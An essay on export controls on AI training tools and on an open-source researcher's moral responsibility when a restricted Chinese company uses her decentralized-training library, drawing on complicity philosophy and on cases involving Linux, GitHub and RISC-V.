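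Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) used experiments by Charles and colleagues to estimate how much efficiency is lost when training is split across sites. Going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting computing by a factor of 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of the governance problems, is more optimistic. It cites the same researchers' finding that distributed methods work better as models grow and can beat ordinary training in some settings.

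Suppose the Chinese company owns three equal data centres in different cities. At Epoch AI's rate, a run across all three needs $1.5^{\log_8 3}\approx1.24$ times as much computing as it would at a single site, so the three together do the work of about 2.4 sites. If the company could otherwise use only one site per model, the method more than doubles the largest run it can attempt. But a wealthy company could also link its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates a run using ten gigawatts of power across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The library would mainly save such a company the price of the cables.

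The method can also use mixed hardware. In a test on two types of Google chip, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reported that the slowest groups were 18 per cent behind the fastest. The chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time when every group had to wait for the others, and all the time when the groups carried on without waiting. The model scored about as well either way. It had only 2 billion parameters, and both types of chip came from the same maker, so combining Huawei and Nvidia chips would be harder.

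Larger models are possible. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reported pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second network. Google's 12-billion-parameter run across four US regions needed 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that slow connections were unlikely to limit the size of internet runs soon, and that the real difficulty was gathering enough chips.

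At that point the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models. Their computing was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the leading developers. Epoch AI calculated that the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but doubted that the trends would hold. It inferred from two existing networks that networks for internet training could grow by a factor of between 30 and 3,000. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, at its peak had enough computing power for a run of about $2\times10^{25}$ operations in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI computing for a run of $3\times10^{27}$ operations.

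Such a wide range is of little use for judging any particular restricted party, and Epoch AI was estimating how many independent owners would pool their machines. A listed company that already owns several data centres doesn't have to recruit volunteers. It would lose less efficiency because it would have fewer sites, but it would still be limited to the chips it had managed to buy. The public runs show that the method works, but not that a listed company has trained a large model with it.

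### A worked example

In this example, the researcher publishes an efficiency technique that saves 30 per cent of the computing in any training run. The Chinese company has 2,000 H100-class chips, which run at 40 per cent of peak speed, and cannot get more. The technique works on them immediately. If the researcher had kept it private, another group would have published an equivalent six months later, which is slightly less time than outsiders took to rebuild DiLoCo from Google's paper.

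With the technique, each month of chip time does as much training as $1/0.7\approx1.43$ months did before. Over the six months before the rival version would have appeared, the company gains

$$6\times\left(\frac{1}{0.7}-1\right)\approx2.6\ \text{months}$$

of training at its old efficiency. After that the researcher's release contributes nothing more, because the company would have had the technique anyway.

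The company can use this gain in different ways:

- If it wants to train a particular model, a six-month run finishes in 4.2 months.
- If its deadline is fixed, it can train with 43 per cent more effective computing. At fivefold growth a year, the leading developers take about 2.7 months to increase their computing by that much.
- If it wants to save money, it gets the same model for 30 per cent less chip time.

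The company's chips perform about $1.25\times10^{25}$ operations in six months, and the technique adds the equivalent of about $5.4\times10^{24}$ more. The gain from this single free release is roughly eleven times the computing that went into Covenant-72B, the biggest public training run over the internet, though it does not put the company ahead of anyone.

The gain depends heavily on how soon a rival version would have appeared and how much the company had already saved by similar means. If a rival version came after one month, the gain would be 0.43 months of training, and if nobody reinvented the technique for two years, it would be more than ten months. If the company's engineers had already saved 20 per cent, the release would reduce its costs only from 0.8 to 0.7 of the original, and the gain over six months would fall to about 0.9 months.

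The time needed to adapt the technique to Chinese chips may have little effect on the result. If the company needs two months to adapt the researcher's version, it would probably have needed two months to adapt the rival's version too, so her release still gives it a six-month head start.

The example also shows that a researcher does not necessarily contribute more as she becomes more involved with the company. If she answers the engineer's questions and gets the technique running a month earlier, she adds about 0.43 months of training. Merging his patch saves his colleagues some work but adds little or no training.

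Running the server may contribute least, although it involves her most closely in the training run. In Google's design, the central synchronizer needs no AI chips and does fairly simple arithmetic, so the company could run it on ordinary computers with her published code. Her help would matter more if the company had nobody who could keep the system working. Direct help from a chipmaker's engineers, who know unpublished details, could add more than any of this. Estimating how much a release adds does not settle the moral question of whether its publisher deserves less blame because someone else would soon have released the same thing.

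### Chinese alternatives

A Chinese company's own engineers could well produce the replacement, which the example assumes comes from a rival group. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a larger mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Its initial software ran the chips at 18.9 per cent of peak speed. Huawei raised this to 30.0 per cent, partly by sending less data between machines and partly by predicting which parts of the model would be busiest and spreading them across the chips. Each chip then did nearly 60 per cent more training, compared with the 43 per cent that the researcher's technique adds in the example.

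Zhipu also has its own framework for reinforcement learning, slime, and Huawei has a general library, MindSpore, that does not depend on PyTorch. These alternatives are not fully independent, since the Ascend version of Megatron still needs Nvidia's code. If Nvidia stopped publishing new versions, Huawei could keep the last one and develop it alone. The loss would mainly be staff time, because Huawei's engineers would have to make the improvements that Nvidia's engineers now provide for free.

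Chinese labs also release useful methods. Zhipu's GLM-5 uses a sparse form of attention that DeepSeek released in 2025, which compares each token only with the most relevant earlier ones. Zhipu estimates that it cuts the computing for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. Because DeepSeek had published the method, Zhipu could add it to a nearly finished model using 20 billion tokens of extra training, compared with the 944 billion DeepSeek had used. DeepSeek also released several of its own training libraries in February 2025, including one that handles the heavy traffic between chips in mixture-of-experts models.

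Work on the Muon optimizer has passed between the United States and China in both directions. Jordan and colleagues published Muon in the United States, and the Beijing developer Moonshot AI then showed how to use it on large models. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Zyphra, cites Moonshot's paper and GLM-5. Those citations are weak evidence of what Zyphra gained, but an American researcher who withheld a method would clearly not be cutting off China's only source of ideas.

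### Chips as the tighter limit

A company that lacks chips can't make up the shortage with any one piece of software. Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centres at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. That is 37 times the number of chips Huawei used for Pangu Ultra, and an H100 is more powerful than the Ascend chips of that generation. A technique that gives 43 per cent more training closes little of that gap. The company's American rivals can download it too, so the ratio between them stays the same.

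Software gains multiply, however. If four independent techniques each cut the computation needed for training by 30 per cent, the same chips would do $1/0.7^4\approx4.2$ times as much training, not far short of the leading developers' fivefold growth in a year. Real techniques overlap, so the total gain would be smaller, but successive releases together still help a company with a fixed stock of chips far more than any single one does. A researcher who withholds her own library does little to reduce that benefit.

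## Moral responsibility for what strangers do with a tool

Suppose the researcher's library did save the Chinese company two or three months of training. It does not follow that she is to blame for what the company trained, since she never asked it to use her code and may not know that it has. Anyone who holds her morally responsible has to defend five premises:

1. Releasing the tool adds to restricted training.
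2. The developer could foresee this.
3. She could have withheld, delayed or limited the release at an acceptable cost.
4. Another person's free choice does not cancel her responsibility for a contribution she foresaw.
5. The restriction is justified.

If all five premises are true, she shares responsibility for the restricted training that her release made possible. One can judge her private help to the company by the same premises, replacing "release" with whatever she did for it.

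### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer can argue that her release made no difference because another group would soon have released the same tool. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar excuse in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). George, a young chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague warns him that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will push the work along faster.

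Williams thought that utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total effect on people's welfare, obviously implies that George should take the job. He objected that it leaves out an idea most people hold, that each of us is specially responsible for what he does himself.

Jonathan Glover defended judging acts by their consequences in a 1975 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). But he thought the weapons scientist's calculation usually leaves out some of the consequences. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful work, which the rival probably wouldn't have done. His refusal may also make such research a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive his employers every day, and he may find it hard not to deceive people outside work too. Glover admitted that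 these effects will not always justify refusing, and that a scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might be right to accept.

For a published tool, the excuse that someone else would have released an equivalent depends mostly on how soon that would have happened, since the researcher still gave the company whatever it gained before then. A developer may tell reviewers that her method is new and tell critics that anyone would have found it. Both claims could be true if a rival was close behind, but her own estimate of how close is unlikely to be impartial.

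In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) argues that an arms dealer who says others would sell the weapons anyway must still justify his own sales. The dealer can appeal to the sales he prevents only if he deals in order to prevent them. A consultant who takes the company's contract to keep it from a less scrupulous rival, and then steers the work away from military uses, has something like George's excuse. She does not have that excuse if she takes the contract for the fee and thinks of the rival only afterwards.

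Gardner also held that someone who lends a burglar tools is complicit if the burglar uses them, even if the burglar could have got in without them. On this view, if the company's engineers used the researcher's library, she cannot clear herself by showing that they could have written their own.

### A thousand contributors

Large frameworks have many authors. Suppose a thousand people each wrote one line of a framework that saved the company a month of chip time, and each says her own line made no difference.

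Glover answered this kind of claim with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. On their first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each takes a single bean from every bowl and tells himself that nobody will notice one bean. The villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person who adds to it is responsible for a fraction of it rather than none. Under this principle of divisibility, each of the thousand contributors is responsible for $720/1000$ of an hour of the company's chip time, or about 43 minutes.

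The arithmetic is less helpful when the lines of code depend on one another. If removing any one line would crash the framework, each contributor could be said to be responsible for the whole framework working, though someone else would probably have written a missing line within hours.

The bandits' relationship to one another seems to matter more than their shares. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan argue that members of a group can deserve blame for one another's contributions, and for more of them when they share intentions, influence each other and have common knowledge of what they are doing. The bandits planned a robbery together, while the contributors share a plan to build a good framework, which is very different from a plan to help a listed company. The maintainers bear more responsibility than the other contributors because they hear from users and choose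 what to merge.

Small contributions can also look smaller than they are. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the essay, uses the term "size illusion" for the mistake of thinking that help is insignificant because the whole problem is huge. Two or three months of extra training would do little to close the gap between the company and its American rivals, but could matter a lot to the people its model will be used to track.

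As Pauer-Studer (2018) explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) holds someone accountable for what a group does, "independently of the actual difference I make", if she intentionally takes part. In one of Kutz's examples, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it also uses them to make land mines. The engineer may dislike this, but his constant work with the company makes him a participant.

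An author who only publishes has no joint project with the company, so Kutz's principle does not apply to her until she signs a contract. She might then say that she only adjusts how often the sites exchange results. Kutz thought that people cannot really sustain such a narrow view of their own work, but Pauer-Studer replies that some people do so easily, through rationalisation or self-deception. Pauer-Studer would ask whether the description makes sense given what the organisation does, whatever the person believes.

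### What the developer could foresee

In March 2010 a group concerned with computer ethics began a public statement of principles known as "the Rules". Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, reported that more than fifty people from nine countries had signed it. Under the Rules, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are each morally responsible for the effects they could reasonably foresee. They must also make a reasonable effort to consider the wider system in which people will use it, so a developer can't excuse herself by saying she never thought about it.

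This standard is broad. Quantum computers will be able to break common forms of encryption, and Grodzinsky and colleagues suggest that the people who build them are responsible for the effects on society, even if they never read anyone's messages. By the same reasoning, a researcher who releases a popular training library is responsible for its use by listed companies, because she can be almost certain that some of them will download it.

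Foreseeing misuse is not enough to make someone blameworthy. A mapmaker might publish an accurate map of the mountain paths near a border, knowing that smugglers buy maps. If a smuggler used it, hardly anyone would blame her, because hikers and rescue teams need the same paths. She would be easier to blame if she also printed the hours when each path is unguarded. She would foresee the same smugglers in both cases, but those hours are of little use to anyone else.

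Most of a training library has ordinary uses. A guide to keeping each rented site below BIS's threshold for computing power would mainly help restricted parties evade export controls, as would a guide to disguising the traffic between sites so that landlords don't notice the sites are training one model. Researchers can easily leave out such guides, which universities don't need.

### What withholding would cost

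A locksmith writes a textbook that teaches apprentices to open common locks. Burglars can read it too. While writing it, he discovers that a lock on thousands of front doors opens with a bent paper clip. He tells the manufacturer and leaves the discovery out of the book for a year. His apprentices lose very little, and by the time burglars read about the lock, many households have replaced it.

Delaying disclosure of a flaw in a lock works because somebody fixes the locks in the meantime, but nobody can protect the world from a better AI training method in the same way. If the researcher holds back her library for three months, the company gets it three months later. The delay may still be worthwhile if the tool is new and officials or other laboratories can use the time, but it is less valuable when there is nothing specific to wait for.

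Withholding the library altogether would cost many other people more than it costs the company:

- Safety researchers outside the large companies often have to train models to learn why they go wrong. To test whether a certain kind of training makes a model deceptive, they need to train it both with and without that step. If each run costs $100,000, a group with $300,000 can afford three. An efficiency technique that cuts the cost by 30 per cent gives them a fourth.
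- Three universities with 64 chips each could use a low-communication library to train one model together that none of them could train alone.
- A Norwegian or Japanese institute would lose the library too, although no restriction is aimed at it, and it might well turn to a Chinese alternative.

Most users are harmless, but a few restricted parties can still account for most of the use. Suppose ten restricted companies have 2,000 chips each and a thousand university groups have eight each. The companies are 1 per cent of the users but have 71 per cent of the chips, so a technique that speeds up every chip equally would mostly speed up restricted parties. However, a company with 2,000 chips probably has engineers who could achieve much of the speedup themselves, as Huawei's did, while a group with eight chips relies on what others publish. The universities may therefore gain more from the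 release than their share of the chips suggests.

Grodzinsky and colleagues cite a precautionary principle from work on nanotechnology, under which people should refrain from an action that might cause harm or take steps to reduce the harm. The principle does not clearly favor either releasing or withholding the library, because withholding it might also cause harm.

A developer might still want to withhold the tool so that nothing bad comes about through her. Glover connects this attitude with the Russian novelist Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer when someone keeps her own hands clean. If the developer never publishes the tool, universities lose the use of it.

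She has few good options in between. If she screens people before giving them the code, she may lose the legal protection for published software. Publishing the paper without the code would delay outsiders by some months, but it would delay small groups more than large ones.

If she turns down the company's contract, she loses her fee and nobody else loses anything. The premise that the loss is acceptable is therefore much easier to defend for work she does for the company alone than for a general release.

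### The company's own choice

The smuggler is responsible for smuggling, but that doesn't settle whether the mapmaker is responsible for anything. Gardner discusses a man who pays a hitman. Only the hitman is the killer, because he does the killing himself, but the other man's payment still led to the death, and he has to answer for making it. In Gardner's view, accomplices affect the world through what other people do, so another person's free choice is part of every case of complicity and can't by itself be an excuse.

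Williams sometimes supports the other side. In his second example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, and tells a visitor named Jim that he will spare nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses and the captain says that Jim left him no alternative, the captain is lying. Williams thinks that describing the deaths as Jim's effect on the world overlooks the captain's own plans.

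The Chinese company also has its own plans, and the library did not make it train anything. But Williams was arguing against the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, and the researcher did supply the tool. His argument gives her a good reason to accept less responsibility than the company, but not to reject it entirely.

How much less responsibility a toolmaker bears depends partly on how directly the tool leads to the harm. Kaiserman, a philosopher of law, quotes an English judge's example of a gun seller who knows that the buyer intends to murder someone and does not care whether the victim lives. Nobody would excuse the seller just because the buyer pulled the trigger. But the seller knew who the buyer was and what murder he planned. A software library's author usually doesn't know who will use her code to cause harm or what that harm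 will be, and the company's staff make thousands of decisions between downloading the code and finishing a model.

### Whether the restriction is justified

The first four premises could all be true even if the researcher did nothing wrong. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrongdoing. Training a shopping assistant on lawfully bought chips is not wrong, and it does not become wrong just because the company is on a restricted list. If there is no good reason for the restriction, the researcher has helped the company do something harmless.

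A defender of the restriction can argue that nobody outside the company can tell in advance which of its models will serve the army or the intelligence services, and that the company may not be free to refuse to work with them. On this view, a broad restriction is a reasonable precaution, and people who weaken it put others at risk even if most of the company's models turn out to be harmless.

A critic can answer that the restriction covers hospital software as well as weapons, that the government seldom publishes its evidence, and that officials have held back listings for diplomatic reasons, as they did with DeepSeek. Some supporters of the restrictions also have the commercial aim of keeping American companies ahead. A programmer in Shenzhen may not feel morally bound by a rule meant to hold his country back. An American may agree with him and think helping the company is no worse than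 helping anyone else.

Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* quotes Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle, telling *The Times* in 2006 that he did not worry when people used his guns for "national liberation or defence", but that the killing of peaceful people distressed him. A library's author can also judge her work by how people use it. If the company's model reads X-rays, she may be glad to have helped, even if the company is restricted. If it picks out members of a banned religion for arrest, her help contributes to a serious wrong, and would do so even if no government restricted the company. A wrongful use can therefore replace the justified restriction in the fifth premise and still complete the argument.

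A developer who wrongly believes a restriction is unjust has still contributed to a wrong, though she deserves less blame if she has thought about it carefully. She deserves more if she reached her opinion the week the company offered her a contract. An American developer also has a reason to comply that her European co-maintainer lacks, because her own elected government made the rule and she may owe it some obedience even when she disagrees. How strong that reason is depends on one's view of the duty to obey the law.

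Many developers will simply be unsure. Suppose $p$ is the probability that the restriction is justified, $H$ is the harm her help does if it is, $C$ is the good it does the company's users if it isn't, and $B$ is the benefit to everyone else. If she goes by expected consequences alone, she should refuse to help when

$$pH>B+(1-p)C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{B+C}{H+C}.$$

Let $H$ be 10 and $C$ be 3, in arbitrary units. Publishing the library benefits many other people, so let $B$ be 8. She should then withhold it only if she is more than 85 per cent sure that the restriction is justified. The contract benefits almost nobody else, so let $B$ be 1, and she should refuse it if she is more than 31 per cent sure. The numbers are invented, but someone who thinks the restriction is as likely to be justified as not could reasonably publish the library and turn down the contract.

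### Blame, care and response

Blame is for what someone has already done, and it requires either all five premises or the first four plus a wrongful use. A duty to take care applies before any misuse. It requires a developer to think about who will use her tool and to take easy precautions, and she can neglect it even if no harm follows. A duty to respond begins when she learns of misuse, even if she has done nothing wrong.

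The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses a similar distinction by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated the responsibility that goes with a role from causal responsibility and liability. Because of her role, people expect a maintainer to deal with problems in her project, including those she did not cause.

The biologist Arthur Galston acted on the duty to respond when he campaigned against American forces' spraying of defoliants in Vietnam. His early research on plant growth had contributed to the development of those defoliants. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* quotes his view that a scientist's responsibility "does not cease with publication". He could not withdraw his findings, but his knowledge and standing gave his objections weight.

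For the researcher, these duties have different weights in each of the five acts.

A researcher deserves little or no blame for publicly releasing a general library, because withholding it would harm other people too much. The case for blame is stronger if the method is new, gives restricted parties a large advantage and has few other users. Lepora and Goodin grade contributions to a wrong by how close they are to it, how reversible they are and how often they occur. Publishing is remote from the wrong and happens once, but nobody can reverse it, so she has to take care before the release. If she later learns of misuse, deleting the repository would mostly hurt her other users.

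The researcher's responsibility for merging the patch depends on who else uses the company's chips. If universities in several countries use them, merging is much like publishing. If hardly anyone outside the company does, she is in effect maintaining the company's software in public, and she should ask herself why. If she learns of a wrongful use, she can stop merging changes that serve only that company.

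**Helping the engineer.** She now knows one user and can ask what he is training. According to georgia15's reading notes on *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin hold that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even if the helper does not share the wrongdoer's purpose. If she knows that his model will track dissidents, she can't excuse herself by saying she likes to be helpful. Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016) distinguishes enabling, facilitating and condoning harm. She would be facilitating harm if she fixed the engineer's training run, and condoning it if she only congratulated him on the finished model.

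Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarises their view that consultants who customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime are co-principals, full partners in the harm, like the getaway driver in a bank robbery. If the company's model serves a similar purpose, a researcher who adapts her library to its data centres under contract is a partner too. Her duty of care is also at its strictest, because she can find out what the model is for before she signs and can refuse without much harm to anyone else. If the company only wants a shopping assistant, and she reasonably believes so, she bears much less responsibility.

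A researcher who runs a server for the company's training run contributes directly, not only through the company's choices, because her machine does part of the training. The server may add very little to the run, so anyone who measures blame by the difference a person makes would blame her less for running it than for releasing a new technique to everyone. Kutz would instead look at her part in the project. If she discovers that the model has a wrongful purpose and switches off the server, the company might replace it within a day, but she would no longer be taking part.

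## Open-source norms on who may use the code

Many open-source developers would say that it is none of the researcher's business whether the Chinese company uses her library. Under a norm almost as old as the open-source movement, anyone may use open-source code for any purpose, and code whose licence excludes anyone is not open source. The norm covers her first act, publishing to all, but it does not settle the other four, because the right to use code does not include a right to its author's time.

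### Any person, any purpose

The norm comes from two definitions. The older is from the GNU Project, which the programmer Richard Stallman started in the 1980s to build a free operating system. The project's *What is Free Software?* lists four essential freedoms. The first, known as freedom 0, is to run a program "as you wish, for any purpose". It extends to any person or organisation, and users do not have to tell the developer what they are doing.

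In 1997, Bruce Perens wrote a policy for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, which he soon adapted into the Open Source Definition. Clause 5 bars licences from discriminating against any person or group, and clause 6 bars them from restricting any field of work, such as business or genetic research. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), clause 5 exists because projects benefit when the widest variety of people can contribute, and clause 6 because the movement wants commercial users to join.

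The Open Source Initiative lets a licence warn users about export rules and remind them to obey the law, but the licence may not make those rules part of its terms. The GNU Project says developers must refuse to make such rules a condition of use, so that one government's restrictions do not reach people outside its jurisdiction. It considers such a condition a potential problem even if the rules hardly affect free software today, because the law could change.

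That worry is realistic for training tools. A clause requiring users to obey the EAR would have little effect now, because the EAR exclude published software. But if BIS narrowed that exclusion, as it did for gun files, a university in Brazil could breach the library's licence by ignoring an American rule that did not otherwise apply to it.

### Arguments over the norm

Stallman's main argument in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* concerns what would happen if many authors restricted use. An operating system has hundreds of components. If one author banned meat processing, another banned military work and another allowed only rap music, users would have to check every licence before each task, and he thinks most would switch to proprietary software. The argument applies well to AI, where one training run may depend on PyTorch, Megatron-LM, FlashAttention and the researcher's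 library, all by different authors.

He also thinks restrictions would fail against the worst users. Developers have to enforce licences through the courts, and a state that tortures people will not let its courts stop it. He does not think developers should have the power to restrict use in any case. He compares a general program to a pen, whose maker cannot set conditions on what people write, even if somebody uses it to order the torture of a dissident.

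In *The Open Source Definition*, Perens (1999) describes a program for designing electronics that the University of California at Berkeley released under a licence barring the South African police from using it. Perens called the sentiment laudable in the time of apartheid. But the ban remained after apartheid ended, and anyone who built on the program had to keep the ban.

The ban could have been better drafted, so that it expired. A licence could also stay current by excluding whoever is on the Entity List at the time, but then a US government committee would decide who may use the code, and programmers in China would have little reason to contribute to the project.

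Stallman's argument about tangled licences is weaker if everyone adopts the same short list of forbidden uses. Few developers would object to a ban on torture, but he would presumably reply that they would soon disagree about what else to ban. He says he would oppose a ban on military use because he does not condemn fighting back.

The comparison with a pen also fits AI less well. Paris and colleagues point out that misuse is a central risk of openly released AI models but much less of a concern for traditional software. A training library is closer to traditional software, since it does no harm until someone has trained a model with it, but the more it is built for one kind of user, the less it resembles a pen. Stallman accepts that developers control what a program is good for by choosing its features, and that they need not write features that would mainly serve purposes they dislike.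 Under the norm, then, a researcher can reject a feature for disguising traffic between rented data centres, but she can't use the licence to forbid someone else to add it.

### The Russian maintainers of Linux

The licence of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, lets anyone use the code, including sanctioned Russian companies. But in October 2024 the project removed about a dozen developers with Russian connections from its MAINTAINERS file, which lists who looks after each part of the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, gave "various compliance requirements" as the only reason in his patch of 18 October, and wrote that the developers could return if they provided "sufficient documentation". In a reply on the kernel mailing list, Wunner (2024) quotes another developer, Geert Uytterhoeven, who found this very vague.

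Most of the delisted Linux maintainers had Russian email addresses, according to Tyson in *Linus Torvalds slams supporters of delisted Russian driver maintainers as ‘trolls’*. Their code stayed in the kernel. Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed much of the protest over their removal on Russian trolls and told critics to read the news about sanctions.

Bottomley (2024) gave a fuller explanation on 24 October, in reply to a farewell post by Serge Semin, one of the removed maintainers. Bottomley apologised for how the project had handled the matter and summarised its legal advice. Under that advice, nobody could be in the file if their company was on the SDN List, subject to an OFAC sanctions programme, or owned by a company on the list. Semin's employer was on the list. Bottomley wrote that the project could not ignore US law because its infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the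 United States, and he hoped it would not also have to remove existing patches.

Developers were therefore removed because of their employers, not their nationality, though the original patch did not make this clear. A former kernel developer protested in *On Linux MAINTAINERS file removal of Russian developers* (2024) that people contribute to Linux as individuals and that their employers should not matter. The essay accepts that anyone the government had personally listed would have to be removed. It compares removal because of an employer to *Sippenhaft*, the German practice of punishing people for their relatives' crimes, but concedes that losing a place in a file is far milder. If the law left no choice, the former developer would at least have expected a note in the file regretting the removals.

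The complaint about secrecy is hard to answer. In December, geert (2024) was still asking for a public statement from the Linux Foundation's lawyers and a documented procedure, in a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN titled *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?*. A talk at an invitation-only meeting three months earlier had apparently covered the reasons. The foundation published its general guidance on sanctions at the end of January 2025. The complaint about individuals is legally weaker. If helping an employee counts as a service to his employer, as the foundation believes, it does not matter that he has done nothing wrong.

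Free-software principles do not clearly forbid the removals either. The GNU Project says the freedom to distribute a modified version does not include a right to take part in someone else's project. The Open Source Initiative's reason for clause 5 is that everyone should be equally eligible to contribute, which weighs against the removals, but the clause governs only licences.

If the Chinese company's engineer became a maintainer of the code for his employer's chips, the researcher would not have to remove him under the Linux advice, because the company is only on the Entity List. If OFAC listed the company, she would have to remove him, but the company could still download every release.

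### GitHub in sanctioned countries

Most open-source projects depend on a company to host their code, and the host has its own legal duties. In July 2019 GitHub, a US company owned by Microsoft, confirmed that it had blocked users in Iran, Syria, Crimea and elsewhere to comply with US sanctions, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019). GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, called the effect on people "painful".

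In *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019), GitHub explained that developers in sanctioned countries could still use and contribute to public repositories but had lost access to private ones. They could regain access to a private repository by making it public, a harsh choice for anyone with unfinished or confidential work.

GitHub then lobbied for an exception. In January 2021 it announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) that the US government had licensed it to offer all its services, public and private, free and paid, to developers in Iran. A volunteer project could hardly have done the same, since it would have lacked the lawyers and the standing in Washington.

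GitHub now also serves developers in Cuba, but not in North Korea. In Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk, it offers limited free services, such as public repositories, for personal communication. It bases these restrictions on location, which it infers from data such as IP addresses and payment history, rather than on nationality or ethnicity. It may restrict people on the SDN List and other blocked parties wherever they are.

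GitHub's terms also forbid using the site for purposes prohibited by part 744 of the EAR, which contains the rules on support and on the Entity List. So a project can release its code under a licence that excludes nobody but host it on a site whose terms exclude some users. If GitHub closed the company's accounts, the engineer could no longer file bug reports there, but a colleague elsewhere could still send him the library, because the licence allows anyone to pass it on.

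### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

RISC-V is an open instruction set (the commands a processor understands) that anyone may design chips around without paying royalties. An American foundation managed it from 2015. According to RISC-V International, its successor, the foundation first said in December 2018 that it intended to move to Switzerland, because it had heard concerns from around the world about whether access to the technology would continue.

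The RISC-V Foundation had more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei, shortly before it moved from the United States to Switzerland, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. Several foreign members had raised concerns about possible US trade restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *RISC-V Plans to Move From the US to Switzerland* reported that the foundation denied moving because of any one country, company or government. But the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world had said they would prefer it to be outside the United States.

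American interest continued after the move. On 2 November 2023 Representatives Mike Gallagher and Raja Krishnamoorthi, Senator Marco Rubio and others wrote to the Commerce Secretary. According to Lincoln Daily News' *US lawmakers press Biden for plans on Chinese use*, the 18 signatories included five Democrats. They urged the department to require US persons to get an export licence before working with China on RISC-V (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2023). They also named two Entity List members, the chip designer HiSilicon and the National University of Defense Technology, among the leading participants in a new Chinese standards committee.

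Such a requirement would have been new. US controls did not cover chip architectures except in narrow circumstances, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two years later, a Senate letter to BIS, released by Senator Warner's office (2025), still said the agency had historically treated most open-source technology as outside the EAR. It also warned that China's leaders saw open source as a way around American controls.

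The lawmakers wanted to require licenses for Americans' collaboration on the instruction set, not to withdraw the published version, which would have been impossible. A foundation's Swiss address would not protect Americans from that requirement. If the researcher handed her project to a Swiss foundation, its European maintainers could merge the company's patch with less risk under US law. She would still be a US person, and the same rules would apply to any help she gave the engineer.

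The RISC-V proposal comes closest to a rule that could cover open work on training tools. It would have required a licence for collaboration like the researcher's patch review and bug reports, whether or not the code was public.

### Licences that forbid uses

Some AI developers use licences that depart from the norm. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people copy and modify a model or program but ban certain uses, such as surveillance or generating misinformation. A variant, OpenRAIL, keeps many of the other features of open source. Paris and colleagues note that many developers who call their models "open" also restrict some uses. None of these licences meets clause 6 of the Open Source Definition. The Open Source Initiative's separate definition of open-source AI, released in October 2024, also requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.

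Most such bans restrict what the code is used for, not who uses it. A licence that bans surveillance would allow the listed Chinese company to train a shopping assistant but forbid an unlisted firm to track dissidents. The researcher could use such a licence to object to a wrongful use, but not to enforce export policy. To do that, she would have to name the excluded parties, which would violate clause 5 and might mean her library no longer counts as published software.

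It is uncertain what an author could do about a breach of a licence. Courts have treated the conditions of open-source licences as enforceable through copyright (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*). The leading American case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), concerned a licence for model-railway software that required anyone distributing a changed version to credit the authors and describe the changes. Those conditions govern copying and distribution, which copyright lets an author control.

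A ban on a use, by contrast, may be enforceable only as a contract. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players of an online game who broke its terms by using automated programs to play for them did not infringe copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying, distributing or altering the game. They had at most breached a contract. If judges treated a ban on surveillance in the same way, the researcher would have to show that the company had agreed to a contract and that its breach had caused her a loss, which is difficult when the software is free.

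A clause that gave listed companies no permission at all might be easier to enforce, since a company without a licence arguably infringes copyright just by copying the code. But the researcher would have to discover the copying, then sue in China or somewhere the company has assets. The company could also avoid infringement by rebuilding her method from the paper, because copyright protects the code but not the method. And if she had already released a version under the Apache licence, the company could keep using that version.

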